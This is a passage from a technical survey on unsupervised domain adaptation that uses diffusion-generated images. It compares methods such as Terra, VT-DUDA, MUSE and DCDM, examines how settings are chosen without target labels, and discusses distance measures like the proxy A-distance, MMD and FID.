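The tokens matter less once the training set includes translated source pictures. With only images generated from noise, VT-DUDA averages 73.72% on the twelve Office-Home tasks and Terra 72.18%, both with ELS. Adding translated pictures raises the averages to 76.74% and 76.26%. The inverted noise behind a translated picture already keeps much of the original, which probably leaves less for the tokens to add.

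The number of generated images has a larger effect than the tokens. On Art to Clipart, VT-DUDA with ELS reached 47.74% accuracy with 10 images per class from noise, 59.24% with 50 and 63.46% with 100. The result with 10 images is ten points below plain ELS, which makes sense only if the generated images replace the real source images, as the method's training loss specifies. The full method, which uses 50 images per class from noise plus translated source images, reached 63.26%, so doubling the number of images from noise improved accuracy on this task about as much as adding the translated ones.

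### MUSE: one adapter for several targets

Terra and VT-DUDA still train a new adapter for every pair of source and target. In the MUSE paper of September 2026, Qi and colleagues, a partly different team, train one adapter per source and use it for all of that source's targets. For target number $m$, the adapted weight matrix is

$$W^{(m)} = W_0 + U_{\text{sem}}V_{\text{sem}} + U_{\text{sty}}\,\Omega^{(m)}\,V_{\text{sty}} .$$

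The product $U_{\text{sem}}V_{\text{sem}}$ is a rank-32 branch that all domains share, and it learns what the classes look like. The last term adds the target's style. All targets share the thin matrices $U_{\text{sty}}$ and $V_{\text{sty}}$ in this term, but each target has its own $64 \times 64$ core $\Omega^{(m)}$. MUSE switches the style term off for source images.

For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, the shared parts have 192,000 numbers and each core has 4,096. Three targets need 204,288 numbers in all, against 588,288 for three separate adapters of the same design. Qi and colleagues prove a general version of this saving, but its size depends on the comparison. Three VT-DUDA adapters would have 195,072 numbers for the same matrix, slightly fewer than MUSE, because VT-DUDA has no separate style matrices. (This leaves out VT-DUDA's image network.)

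Each training step makes two passes through the model:

- In the source pass, the model denoises labelled source images with all the cores off. The gradients update only the shared branch.
- In the target pass, the model denoises images from one of the targets with that target's core on. The shared branch takes part in the computation but stays fixed, and the gradients update only the style matrices and cores.

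This removes the weakness in Terra's design, since target images can no longer overwrite what the adapter learned from labelled source images. MUSE also penalizes the products $(\Omega^{(i)})^\top\Omega^{(j)}$ to keep the cores of different targets from becoming alike. It picks the target for each training step at random, with probability proportional to that target's recent denoising loss, so harder targets get more training.

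Qi and colleagues removed each part in turn and measured the change in average accuracy on Office-Home, in points.

| Change to MUSE | MCC | ELS | SSRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target images also update the shared branch | −1.97 | −2.59 | −1.03 |
| No penalty on similar cores | −1.31 | −1.99 | −1.11 |
| Every target equally likely at each step | −0.79 | −0.79 | −1.21 |

The separate gradient paths matter most with MCC and ELS. Without them, MUSE reaches 74.98% with ELS, below the 76.26% that Terra reaches with separate adapters, so sharing one adapter among several targets seems to help only if the class information is protected. With SSRT, all three changes lower accuracy by about a point.

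The separation is incomplete because the target pass trains the style term to reproduce whole target images, and nothing in the loss restricts it to colours and textures. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that when the domains differ in viewpoint or level of abstraction, the style term may alter details that identify the class. Going from photographs to simple drawings is such a shift.

### Whether fine-tuning is needed

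SDXL can draw a mug in a clipart style without any training on Office-Home. Zhuang and colleagues therefore use five versions of prompt-only generation as baselines, and both later papers include them. The first version uses only the class name. The second adds the phrase "an everyday object in office and home" and one of 50 general styles written by GPT-4. The third replaces the style with the target domain's name, and the fourth uses 50 GPT-4 descriptions of the target's style. The fifth takes the images from the fourth and removes those that a classifier labels incorrectly or with low confidence.

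All the results below are averages on Office-Home with ELS as the downstream learner.

| Labelled images for the classifier | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real source images, none generated | 71.84% |
| SDXL, class name only | 69.92% |
| SDXL, general styles | 70.18% |
| SDXL, target's name | 71.04% |
| SDXL, descriptions of the target's style | 73.23% |
| SDXL, descriptions and filtering | 73.99% |
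| DCDM | 73.64% |
| Terra | 76.26% |
| VT-DUDA | 76.74% |
| MUSE | 77.57% |

The prompt-only classifiers seem to have trained without any real labelled images. With only class names as prompts, accuracy on Product was 73.64% for all three sources (Art, Clipart and Real-World), which would be very unlikely if the training set had included source images. A pretrained generator and a list of 65 class names were therefore almost as useful to ELS as a labelled source domain. With good prompts and filtering, they were more useful on average, but less useful on all three tasks whose source was Real-World. The Target Sampler's images, used alone, also did worse than real photographs.

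The wording of the prompt also matters. Naming the target raised accuracy on Clipart from about 57% to 60% but lowered it on Art from 69% to 67%. "Art" is a vague word for a domain that includes paintings and sketches, and the longer descriptions raised accuracy there to 71%. But to write them, someone has to know what the target looks like and describe it, which is harder for an office seen through a particular webcam than for clipart.

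MUSE beats the best prompt-only version on all twelve tasks. Its average lead is 1.7 points when the target is Real-World, 2.6 for Art, 4.9 for Clipart and 5.1 for Product. The lead is smallest on ordinary photographs, which SDXL probably generates well by default, and larger on domains with a more distinctive look.

It is less clear that the fine-tuning produces this lead. When the fine-tuned models generate from noise only, as the prompt-only versions do, MUSE averages 73.97%, VT-DUDA 73.72% and Terra 72.18%. None beats prompts with filtering, and Terra scores below even the unfiltered descriptions. MUSE takes the lead only when its training set also includes translated source images, which give 74.14% alone and 77.57% combined with the images generated from noise.

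One explanation is that the translated pictures bring back real information from the labelled source. Another is that the combined set is larger, which was enough to account for VT-DUDA's gain on Art to Clipart. Neither 2026 paper reports a comparison with equal numbers of images or a test of SDXL translating the source pictures by prompt without fine-tuning. The results show that ELS can beat its own baseline without a fine-tuned generator. The best scores so far come from using fine-tuning and translation together, and the results don't show how much each contributes.

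The comparison with DCDM is also uneven. Qi and colleagues write in the MUSE paper that all the diffusion methods used 50 images per class generated from noise, plus translated images. But their figure for DCDM, 73.64%, is identical to the one Zhang and colleagues published for 200 images per class and no translation. Zhang and colleagues reported 72.65% at 50 images per class. DCDM also starts from a weaker pretrained model than SDXL, so its gap to the newer methods reflects that difference as well as its reliance on pseudo-labels.

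### One target image, or a few

These methods need enough target images to learn a style from. *One-shot Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Personalized Diffusion Models* (Benigmim, Roy et al., 2023) introduces DATUM, which adapts a segmentation network from video-game or simulated street scenes to Cityscapes, given only one unlabelled Cityscapes image.

DATUM uses DreamBooth to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 on random 512 by 512 crops of a single target image. The prompt is "a photo of a $V^*$ urban scene", where $V^*$ is a rare token that comes to represent the target domain's appearance. After training, the same prompt produces convincing Cityscapes-like streets, but the images lack variety. They repeatedly show cars but never buses, trucks or bicycles, because the model has overfitted to one scene.

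Benigmim and colleagues address this by stopping fine-tuning after 200 steps and naming an object in the prompt at generation, as in "a photo of a $V^*$ bus". They name only countable objects, since roads, buildings and sky appear in the background anyway. Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning also generates realistic buses, but the images look little like Cityscapes. The method therefore gets the target style from fine-tuning and the variety from pretraining.

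DATUM's images have no labels, because a prompt can name a bus but does not specify which pixels belong to it. An existing UDA method such as DAFormer therefore trains on the 2,975 generated images as unlabelled target data, together with the labelled game scenes. The generated images enter a downstream learner's loss through the adaptation term $\mathcal R$, whereas Terra's images enter through the classification loss. The approach beat earlier one-shot methods by up to 7.1% in mIoU. Those methods repaint source scenes in the style of the target image, so their layouts are limited to those in the source.

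Overfitting to a few pictures is a wider problem in customising diffusion models. *T-LoRA* (2025) describes how backgrounds and poses from a small training set leak into the output, and notes that LoRA adapters overfit less than full fine-tuning. Using an adapter in place of DreamBooth might therefore let DATUM train for longer, but *T-LoRA* studies customising models for single objects, not domain adaptation.

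Domain Gap Embeddings, a 2024 method by Wang, Chung and colleagues, needs a few target images and no fine-tuning. It uses CLIP, a network trained to place images and their captions close together in one vector space. The method averages the CLIP vectors of the source images and of the target images, and takes the difference as the direction from one domain to the other:

$$g = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{j} E(x^t_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i} E(x^s_i).$$

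Here $E$ is the CLIP image encoder. Adding $g$ to a source image's CLIP vector moves it towards the target domain, and a diffusion model conditioned on CLIP image vectors generates a new image from the result.

The averages capture the content of the images as well as their style, which is a weakness of this method. If three of five target images show mugs, the difference between the averages includes some "mug" features along with the webcam style, and adding it when generating a stapler could blur the class. Using more target images, or the same mix of classes in both averages, would reduce this effect, but matching the mix would require target labels, which are unavailable in UDA.

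### Hours, memory and seconds per image

All three fine-tuning methods ran on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. Qi and colleagues timed VT-DUDA and Terra over 5,000 training steps, while the MUSE paper compares MUSE and Terra over 10,000. The memory figures show peak use during training.

| | Terra | VT-DUDA | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 5,000 steps | 98.2 hours | 112.3 hours | |
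| Fine-tuning on Office-Home, 10,000 steps | 196.4 hours | | 80.8 hours |
| Training memory | 32.4 GiB | 47.1 GiB | 27.8 GiB |
| Time per image from noise | 1.75 s | 3.08 s | 2.08 s |
| Time per translated image | 3.42 s | 4.54 s | 4.23 s |

VT-DUDA would probably take about 225 hours for 10,000 steps, nearly three times as long as MUSE, although the first two rows of the table show it as only 39% slower. Qi and colleagues don't name the benchmark for the 5,000-step times, but Terra's 196.36 hours is exactly twice its 98.18 hours, for twice as many steps, so both times probably cover the twelve tasks of Office-Home. That works out at about 5.9 seconds per step, and Terra's time on the six tasks of Office-31 gives nearly the same rate. The VT-DUDA paper gives 8,000 steps for the main training, which would take about 180 hours.

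MUSE is faster because it needs four training runs on Office-Home, one per source, while Terra needs twelve. Each MUSE run takes about 20 hours, compared with 16 for a Terra run, so someone with a single target would save no time. The three targets also share the 10,000 steps, so each gets about a third of the target batches it would get with Terra.

Sampling takes a large share of the total time, and MUSE does not reduce it. On Office-Home, the twelve tasks need 39,000 images generated from noise at 50 per class. Translating every source picture into each of its three target styles adds about 46,500 more. At the speeds in the table, generating all of these would take about 77 hours with MUSE and 63 with Terra. MUSE fine-tunes 2.4 times as fast as Terra, but is only about 1.6 times as fast when sampling is included. On VisDA-2017, translating all 152,397 renderings with VT-DUDA would take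 eight days, though its algorithm allows for translating only a selected subset.

Prompt-only generation requires no fine-tuning, and its images do not depend on the source, so one set per target works for every source. At 50 images per class, Office-Home would need 13,000 images, which would take about seven and a half hours to generate at MUSE's speed, plus filtering time. With ELS, the best prompt-only version gained about two points over the real source images alone, while MUSE gained nearly six but took roughly 160 hours of computing.

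## Training the classifier and choosing settings without target labels

Training a classifier on generated images is routine, but the researcher must decide how to make the images, how many to use, whether to filter them, and whether they should replace the real source images or be added to them. The best choices vary by task, and finding them by trial and error requires target labels, which a real user of UDA doesn't have.

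### The loss, and where generated images enter it

Training minimises the two-term loss from the first section, which adds a classification loss on labelled images to an adaptation loss that also uses the real, unlabelled target images. The labelled set $\mathcal A$ can now hold real source images, generated images or both. The classification loss on an image is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gives to the image's label.

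The first term is sensitive to wrong inherited labels. Suppose a generated image shows a stapler but is labelled "mug", and the classifier assigns 98% probability to "stapler" and 1% to "mug". The loss on this image is $-\log 0.01 = 4.6$, whereas with the right label it would be 0.02. This one mislabelled image therefore adds more loss than two hundred correctly labelled images classified with the same confidence.

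The second term depends on the downstream learner. Generated images affect only the first term under MCC, which does not compare the domains, but they affect both terms under ELS, which does. If generated images replace the source entirely, the ELS discriminator learns to distinguish them from real target images, and the feature extractor learns to remove the remaining differences. ELS should therefore be less sensitive than MCC to imperfect style, but it cannot correct wrong labels.

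When Zhang and colleagues add the Target Sampler's images to the source, they average the first term over all images equally, so generating more images also gives the generated set more weight.

### Replacing the source or joining it

VT-DUDA and MUSE, the two 2026 methods built on SDXL, leave the real source images out of $\mathcal A$. In the VT-DUDA paper, Qi and colleagues varied the number of images generated from noise for the Art-to-Clipart task.

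| Labelled images | Total | Accuracy with MCC | Accuracy with ELS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Art images, about 37 per class | about 2,400 | 56.83% | 57.79% |
| 10 generated per class | 650 | 40.18% | 47.74% |
| 25 generated per class | 1,625 | 50.54% | 52.83% |
| 50 generated per class | 3,250 | 57.77% | 59.24% |
| 100 generated per class | 6,500 | 61.15% | 63.46% |

With only 10 generated images per class, MCC lost almost 17 points. By interpolation between the rows, generated images match the real ones at about 44 per class for ELS and 47 for MCC, so a generated clipart image was slightly less useful to the classifier than a real painting or sketch. Generation helped on this task because it could supply more images, and accuracy was still rising at 100 per class, the largest number tested.

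The number of generated images matters less when they are added to the real source images than when they replace them. With 50 of the Target Sampler's images per class added, ELS rose from 90.4% to 90.8% on Office-31, and it stayed between 90.8% and 91.1% up to 400 per class. On VisDA-2017, adding 500 per class raised mean accuracy from 83.4% to 84.7%, and from 2,000 to 4,000 per class it stayed between 86.0% and 86.3%. Accuracy on trucks varied more. It was 60.5% at 2,000 images, 54.7% at 3,000 and 59.5% at 4,000. A researcher who cannot check the result has good reason to keep the real source images, because generating too few images then does little harm. Adding generated images can still lower accuracy, as it did by ten points for DCDM when adapting from line drawings to photographs.

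Generating the images takes much less time than fine-tuning, which takes about 17 hours per source on Office-31. For Amazon to Webcam, 50 images for each of 31 classes makes 1,550, about twice the 795 real Webcam images. At MUSE's 2.08 seconds per image, they take about 54 minutes. Translating all 2,817 Amazon pictures at 4.23 seconds each takes another 3.3 hours. Someone comparing image counts can generate the largest set once and train classifiers on parts of it, but changing the adapter rank or number of training steps requires fine-tuning again.

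### Translated images, images from noise, or both

In the MUSE paper, Qi and colleagues trained three downstream learners on translated source images alone, on images generated from noise alone, and on both. The Office-Home averages follow.

| Downstream learner | Real source images | Translated only | From noise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | 72.24% | 73.20% | 73.16% | 76.53% |
| ELS | 71.84% | 74.14% | 73.97% | 77.57% |
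| SSRT | 85.43% | 85.73% | 85.16% | 88.15% |

Either set alone is roughly as good as the real source for SSRT and one to two points better for MCC and ELS. Combining the two sets beats using the better one alone on all twelve tasks with all three learners.

The two sets nearly tie on average, but which one does better depends on the source domain. For every learner, translated images did better than images generated from noise on all three tasks with Real-World as the source, and worse on all three with Clipart as the source. A photograph of a mug gives the sampler a detailed object to repaint, while with a drawing the texture and lighting have to be generated.

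Combining translated images with images generated from noise works better than using either alone because the combined set is larger and more varied. A task has on average about 3,900 source pictures to translate and 3,250 images from noise, so the combined set is about twice as large as either part. Translated pictures keep the poses and backgrounds of real photographs or drawings, while images from noise follow the generator's typical version of an object, such as a mug.

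The Art to Clipart results are mixed on whether translated images help because they are different or only because they add more images. With ELS, doubling the number of images VT-DUDA generates from noise helped about as much as adding translated images, so number alone could explain the gain. With MCC, adding translated images helped more than doubling (65.49% against 61.15%), even though translation can supply at most 37 images per class and doubling supplied 50.

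Adding images can also lower accuracy. On Clipart to Real-World, VT-DUDA with ELS scored 83.30% with images generated from noise and 78.89% after the translated drawings were added. The three-run standard deviation for the lower figure is 0.31 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. MUSE showed no such drop on the same task. Variety probably explains much of the gain from combining the two sets. A test of this would hold the total fixed, for example by comparing 3,250 images from noise with 1,625 of each kind.

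### Filtering

Discarding the images that a classifier labels wrongly or with low confidence raised the Office-Home average for prompt-only generation by 0.8 points. All twelve tasks improved, each by less than two points.

The gain averaged 1.4 points with Real-World as the source and about 0.5 with Clipart, even though prompt-only images are the same for every source. The gain probably varies because the filtering classifier learned from the source. ELS trained from Real-World is the most accurate on each of the other three domains, so it makes the best filter. Filtering is thus one way for source labels to influence a training set that otherwise contains none.

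As an invented example, suppose 80 of 100 images labelled "mug" really show mugs. The filter keeps three quarters of the true mugs and a tenth of the others, which leaves 60 mugs and 2 wrongly labelled images. Wrong labels fall from 20% to about 3%. But the filter discards the 20 mugs that its classifier could not recognise, and those would have been the most useful for training a new classifier. The filtering classifier also mistakes the 2 remaining wrong images for mugs. A filter therefore works well against the generator's random failures but poorly against errors that the classifier shares.

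### How tuning on target labels inflates results

All these choices are hyperparameters, settings that training does not learn. In ordinary supervised learning, the researcher tries several settings and keeps the one with the best accuracy on held-out labelled images. UDA has no labelled target images to hold out, but most researchers have chosen settings using the target test labels anyway.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2021, 35 of which had official code. In 30 of the 35, the code selected models by their accuracy on the full set of target labels, and in three more it used target labels in part. Only 11 of the 35 papers named their selection method, and the code matched the description in only two. Six papers reported using one of three specialised methods that need no target labels,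 such as the reverse validation described below, but the code for five of them used target labels.

This raises the reported accuracy in two ways. One is luck. The accuracy of ELS on Art to Clipart has a standard deviation of 0.83 points between runs, so if a researcher trains ten equally good classifiers and reports the best one, the reported accuracy will be about 1.3 points too high on average. VT-DUDA's gain over plain ELS on that task, with 50 images per class generated from noise, was 1.45 points.

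The other effect, usually larger, is that selection with target labels discards every run that went badly, so a fragile method looks as good as a robust one. A user without labels might pick 10 images per class instead of 100 and lose nearly 16 points on Art to Clipart, a risk that the published maximum would not show.

Unequal tuning also distorts comparisons, because researchers often copy a baseline's old result instead of retuning the baseline. Musgrave and colleagues found that, on the Office-31 task with the widest gap, the best methods in papers from 2021 beat DANN, a standard adversarial alignment method from 2016, by an average of 15.7 points. When they gave every algorithm the same search, with 100 random settings per task and five runs of the best, the widest gap on any Office-31 task shrank to 5.6 points. Average accuracy over the six tasks was 81.3% for a source-only network,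 86.7% for DANN and 88.7% for the best combination, and two adaptation methods scored below the source-only network.

In that comparison, they still selected settings with target labels, but they measured accuracy on target images not used in training. Among methods that beat the source-only network, accuracy on these images was lower than on the target training images, by 1.3 points on Office-31 and 0.4 points on Office-Home. The usual benchmark figures include that advantage because they are measured on the target training images.

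### Scores that need no target labels

A validator is a score that stands in for target accuracy. The simplest is accuracy on labelled source images, which assumes that a classifier good on the source is good on the target. Others use only the classifier's predictions on the $N$ target images. Entropy measures how undecided the predictions are:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i} H(p_i),\qquad H(p_i) = -\sum_{c} p_{ic}\log p_{ic},$$

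where $p_{ic}$ is the probability of class $c$ for image $i$, and a lower value is supposed to be better. Information maximisation subtracts this average from the entropy of the mean prediction, $H\big(\frac1N\sum_i p_i\big)$, so it is high when the classifier is confident about each image and uses all the classes. The batch nuclear norm (BNM) puts the predictions in a table with a row per image and a column per class, and adds up the table's singular values. It also rises with confidence and variety.

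Take 100 target images, 25 from each of four classes, and four imaginary classifiers:

| Classifier | True accuracy | Entropy | Information maximisation | BNM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain and always right | 100% | 0 | 1.39 | 20 |
| Certain that every image is a mug | 25% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Gives every class 25% | 25% | 1.39 | 0 | 5 |
| Certain, but with the four names shuffled so that none is right | 0% | 0 | 1.39 | 20 |

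Entropy cannot distinguish the perfect classifier from the one that labels every image a mug. Information maximisation and BNM can, but no score computed from these predictions alone can distinguish the perfect classifier in the first row from the one in the last row, which shuffles the class names. Real classifiers rarely shuffle every name, but they do confuse classes such as printers and projectors. Both scores also favour equal class sizes, which is wrong for a target like VisDA-2017, where there are far more cars than trucks. MCC already trains the classifier to make confident predictions on target images, so a good entropy score may show only that this training worked.

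Several validators use the source labels or the network's features. Deep embedded validation (DEV) computes the loss on held-out source images, giving more weight to those that a domain classifier rates as more target-like. If hardly any source images resemble the target, few receive a high weight. DEV also applies a correction that divides by the variance of the weights, so the score can become enormous when the weights are nearly equal. Soft neighbourhood density (SND), from *Tune it the Right Way* (2021), measures whether each target image has many close neighbours in feature space, as it would in well-formed clusters, but a network that maps every image to the same point also gets an excellent score.

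Reverse validation adapts a classifier from source to target, uses it to label the target images, then adapts a second classifier from those labeled images back to the source and measures its accuracy against the true source labels. This doubles the training time and can miss a systematic error, for the same reason the cycle-consistency loss can. In the number-line example of Zhao and colleagues, the second adaptation reverses the first one's labeling error, so the reverse accuracy is perfect even though the target labels are wrong.

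Another possible validator is accuracy on a held-out part of the generated set, but these images have the same flaws as the generated training images, such as wrong labels. If a tenth of the "projector" images show printers, a classifier that has learned to label printers as projectors scores higher than one that has not.

### How well the scores rank models

In the 2021 study, Musgrave and colleagues compared information maximisation, DEV and SND with true target accuracy over 1.36 million measurements. None tracked accuracy well, and SND seemed to fall as accuracy rose. The researchers concluded that the accuracy lost by selecting with these scores was much larger than the differences between adaptation algorithms.

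They followed this with a larger benchmark, *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022). They ran ten algorithms with 100 random settings each on 31 tasks and saved the model 20 times per run, for a million saved models in all. For each validator, they measured how well its ranking of the models matched the ranking by true target accuracy. An ordinary rank correlation is misleading because only the top-scoring model gets used, so they gave more weight to models with high scores or high accuracy. On Real-World to Art, entropy had an ordinary correlation of 84.5 out of 100 but a weighted one of 24.7, because models with accuracies from 40% to 70% had almost the same entropy.

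Source accuracy was the best validator on average for Office-31 and Office-Home and for six of the ten algorithms. It did badly on digits and on a 126-class version of DomainNet, where BNM was best. SND was consistently the worst. The three best algorithm-validator pairs all used ClassAMI, a new score that groups the target images by their features and measures how well the groups match the predicted labels.

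None of the ten algorithms trains on generated images, and source accuracy may be a poor way to choose settings for methods that do. A classifier trained on generated clipart should do worse on real paintings than one trained on the paintings, even if it does better on clipart. Choosing by source accuracy would then favour keeping the real source images and adding few generated ones, whether or not that is best for the target. BNM and ClassAMI don't have this particular bias, but they were ranked using models trained on real source images, so a researcher would have to test them again on models trained on generated images.

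Other evidence is mixed. *SALUDA* (2023), on adapting networks for car-mounted laser scanners, describes a way to choose settings without target labels by training each setting twice from different random starts, averaging the validator's scores, and keeping the best setting. Validators based on source accuracy, entropy and information maximisation all led to workable models. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes a "mini 'replication crisis'" in the field and finds that existing validators do not reliably prevent failures when the source data are unavailable or the model adapts during use.

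### Labelling a few target images

*Tune it the Right Way* asks researchers to publish their search code and plot validator scores against accuracy, and it accepts using a small set of target labels to choose settings where label-free selection fails. In the VT-DUDA paper, Qi and colleagues likewise advise checking the final classifier on real target data before deployment. Musgrave and colleagues object that anyone who has target labels should train on them, which turns the problem into semi-supervised adaptation.

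A small labelled target set can reveal a failed run, but it cannot reliably rank settings with similar accuracy. At an accuracy near 60%, 100 labelled images give an estimate with a standard error of about 5 points. That is usually enough to identify the 10-images-per-class setting on Art to Clipart as worse than the 50-image setting, which is more than 11 points higher, but not to distinguish 59.24% from 57.79%. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 9,600 labelled images, more than half of Office-Home, though comparing two classifiers on the same images would take somewhat fewer. The 100 labels are probably more useful for detecting a failed run than for training, since they would add fewer than two images per class across 65 classes.

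## Testing whether the gap has narrowed

Accuracy on the target can be high even if the generated images don't resemble it, because the downstream learner also trains on real target images, which can make up for flaws in the generated ones. A direct test of resemblance is to measure the distance between the generated images and the target images. On Office-31, the Target Sampler's images are slightly closer to the target than the source images are, and DCDM's are much closer. But these measurements don't take labels into account, and they use the same target images that the generators trained on.

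### The proxy A-distance by hand

The proxy A-distance depends on how easily a classifier can tell two sets of images apart. It stands in for the distance in the error bound, which nobody can compute exactly for a deep network. To compare generated images with real webcam pictures:

1. Take equal numbers of each and turn every image into a feature vector with a fixed network.
2. Train a linear classifier on half of the vectors to predict which set each one came from.
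3. Count its mistakes on the other half. The share of mistakes is the error $\varepsilon$.
4. Compute $d = 2(1-2\varepsilon)$.

Suppose there are 400 images of each kind, so the test half has 200 of each. The classifier mistakes 30 generated images for real ones and 26 real images for generated ones. That is 56 mistakes in 400, so $\varepsilon = 0.14$ and $d = 2(1-0.28) = 1.44$. With Amazon pictures in place of the generated ones, it makes only 8 mistakes, so $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $d = 1.92$. With two random sets of webcam pictures, the error would be near 0.5 and the distance near 0. A classifier that made no mistakes would give the maximum distance of 2.

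Each extra percentage point of error lowers the distance $d$ by 0.04, so small test sets give imprecise estimates. The standard error of $d$ is $4\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)/n}$ for $n$ test images, or about 0.07 for the distance of 1.44 above.

Two shortcuts make the measurement invalid. The first is to count the classifier's errors on the vectors it was trained on. A ResNet-50 feature vector has 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier can almost always separate 498 such vectors from another 498, however they are labelled, so even two random halves of the same domain would have a distance of 2. The second is to use sets of very different sizes. With 6,200 generated images and 498 from DSLR, a classifier that always predicts "generated" is wrong only 7.4% of the time, which gives a distance of 1.70 even if the two distributions are identical.

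### Measured distances on Office-31

Zhang and colleagues applied this formula to the Target Sampler on the four Office-31 tasks that involve Amazon. In the DCDM preprint, Zhang and colleagues measured distances for all six tasks. The table gives average distances to the real target images.

| Set compared with the target | Target Sampler, four tasks | DCDM, same four tasks | DCDM, all six tasks |
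|---|---|---|---|
| Real source images | 1.88 | 1.83 | 1.49 |
| Generated images | 1.59 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Augmented source | 1.68 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

(The preprint prints 1.54 as the six-task average for real source images, but the six values average 1.49.)

A distance of 1.88 means that the domain classifier correctly identifies the domain of 97% of images. It still distinguishes the Target Sampler's images from real ones 90% of the time, and DCDM's 72% of the time. If two sets of real target images would have a distance of exactly 0, the Target Sampler closes 15% of the gap on the four tasks and DCDM closes 52%.

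DCDM's result depends strongly on which domain is the target. The average distance falls from 1.87 to 0.51 when Amazon is the source, but only from 1.79 to 1.26 when Amazon is the target. The webcam and DSLR pictures show a few objects per category in one office, so they may be easier for a generator to learn. The generator may also be copying them. DCDM trains on the 498 DSLR pictures and the distance is measured against the same 498, so a generator that reproduced its training pictures would score close to 0. Only a measurement against target images held out from training could separate these explanations.

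The measured distances are also noisy. In the DCDM preprint, Amazon and DSLR are 1.90 apart when Amazon is the source and 1.68 apart when DSLR is. The distance between two fixed sets cannot depend on which one is the source, so the difference must come from the measurement, perhaps from different random splits or from using a different network's features for each task. Zhang and colleagues do not name the features in either paper. The DSLR to Webcam results also suggest noise, because adding the 498 real source images to the 6,200 generated ones raised the distance from 0.33 to 0.51. A mixture's distance should not exceed the weighted average of its parts' distances, which here is 0.36 if the measurement used every image.

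DCDM's improvement on the tasks from Amazon is much larger than this noise. The Target Sampler's decreases of 0.23 to 0.34 would be hard to distinguish from this noise, although the two directions of a pair differ by only 0.03 in that paper.

In the DCDM results, a smaller distance roughly corresponds to better classification. On Amazon to Webcam and Amazon to DSLR, where the generated images were more than 1.3 closer to the target than the source images were, ELS made 40% to 50% fewer errors with the augmented source. On the two tasks with Amazon as the target, where the generated images were about 0.5 closer, it made about 10% fewer. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, and mislabeled images in Amazon limit the accuracy any classifier can reach on it.

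The distance is a poor guide to which training set to use. On all six tasks, the generated images alone are closer to the target than the augmented source is. Yet ELS scored higher with the augmented source on five tasks and reached 100% with both on the sixth.

### Maximum mean discrepancy and Fréchet inception distance

The maximum mean discrepancy, which some downstream learners minimise in training, needs no domain classifier. To compute it, a researcher compares how similar images are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets:

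$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb E\,k(u,u') + \mathbb E\,k(v,v') - 2\,\mathbb E\,k(u,v), \qquad k(u,v)=\exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{\|u-v\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

Here $u$ and $u'$ are feature vectors of two generated images, $v$ and $v'$ are those of two target images, and $k$ is a similarity function that falls from 1 to 0 as vectors move apart. When the two sets have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero.

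If the width $\sigma$ is far smaller than the usual distance between images, every similarity is close to 0, and if it is far larger, every similarity is close to 1. Either way, the discrepancy is near zero for any two sets, so $\sigma$ is commonly set to the median distance between images. The features must come from a network that was not trained to minimise the discrepancy, because such training makes it small whether or not the images are alike.

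The Fréchet inception distance (FID) is the usual score for image generators. It takes features from Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, and summarises each set by its mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_G-\mu_T\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_G+\Sigma_T-2(\Sigma_G\Sigma_T)^{1/2}\big).$$

With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and generated images have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the FID is 0.25. So the score penalizes a generator that gets the average right but produces too little variety.

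FID works poorly on small domains. Inception features have 2,048 dimensions, but DSLR's 498 images can vary along at most 497 directions in that space. Two random halves of DSLR would cover different directions and so have a clearly positive FID, even though they come from the same distribution. Researchers usually compute FID on tens of thousands of images, and VisDA-2017 is the only one of the three benchmarks with that many.

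All three measures depend on the features. If the features come from a network that ignores colour, a colour cast would not add to the measured gap. A flexible enough domain classifier could instead pick up whatever the worst-case network of Odunlami and colleagues detects, and so give every generator a distance near 2, even one whose images are excellent for training.

None of the three uses labels either, so shuffling every inherited label in a generated set would leave all three scores unchanged.

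Differences in class proportions raise the measured distance. Cars, for example, make up 8.3% of DCDM's images for VisDA-2017 but 18.8% of the real photographs. A domain classifier that labels every car "real" and everything else "generated" would give a distance of 0.21, so even perfect images with these class proportions would have a distance of at least 0.21.

### Why t-SNE plots cannot establish a distance

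VT-DUDA and MUSE have the highest average accuracies in the ResNet comparisons, and the evidence on whether they narrow the gap comes from t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional vectors as points on a page. In the VT-DUDA paper, Qi and colleagues plot the webcam class from Art to Clipart and the toy class from Art to Real-World, and conclude that the generated images lie closer to the target than the source images do. In the MUSE paper, Qi and colleagues plot selected classes from three benchmarks and describe the generated images as tending to lie close to the target.

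t-SNE first computes, for each image $i$, how strongly every other image $j$ counts as its neighbour:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|u_i-u_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|u_i-u_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)} .$$

t-SNE adjusts the Gaussian width $\sigma_i$ for each image so that all images have about the same effective number of neighbours, then places the points so that neighbours stay together. Distances beyond the neighbourhood hardly affect the layout. If $\sigma_i$ is 1, a group of images 5 units away gets a weight of about four in a million before scaling, and a group 20 units away gets even less. Both weights are practically zero, so the plot can show the same space between the groups in either case. The layout also changes with the random start and the chosen number of neighbours.

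Overlap in a t-SNE plot does not prove that two sets of features are close, because a linear classifier may still separate them perfectly in the original 2,048 dimensions.

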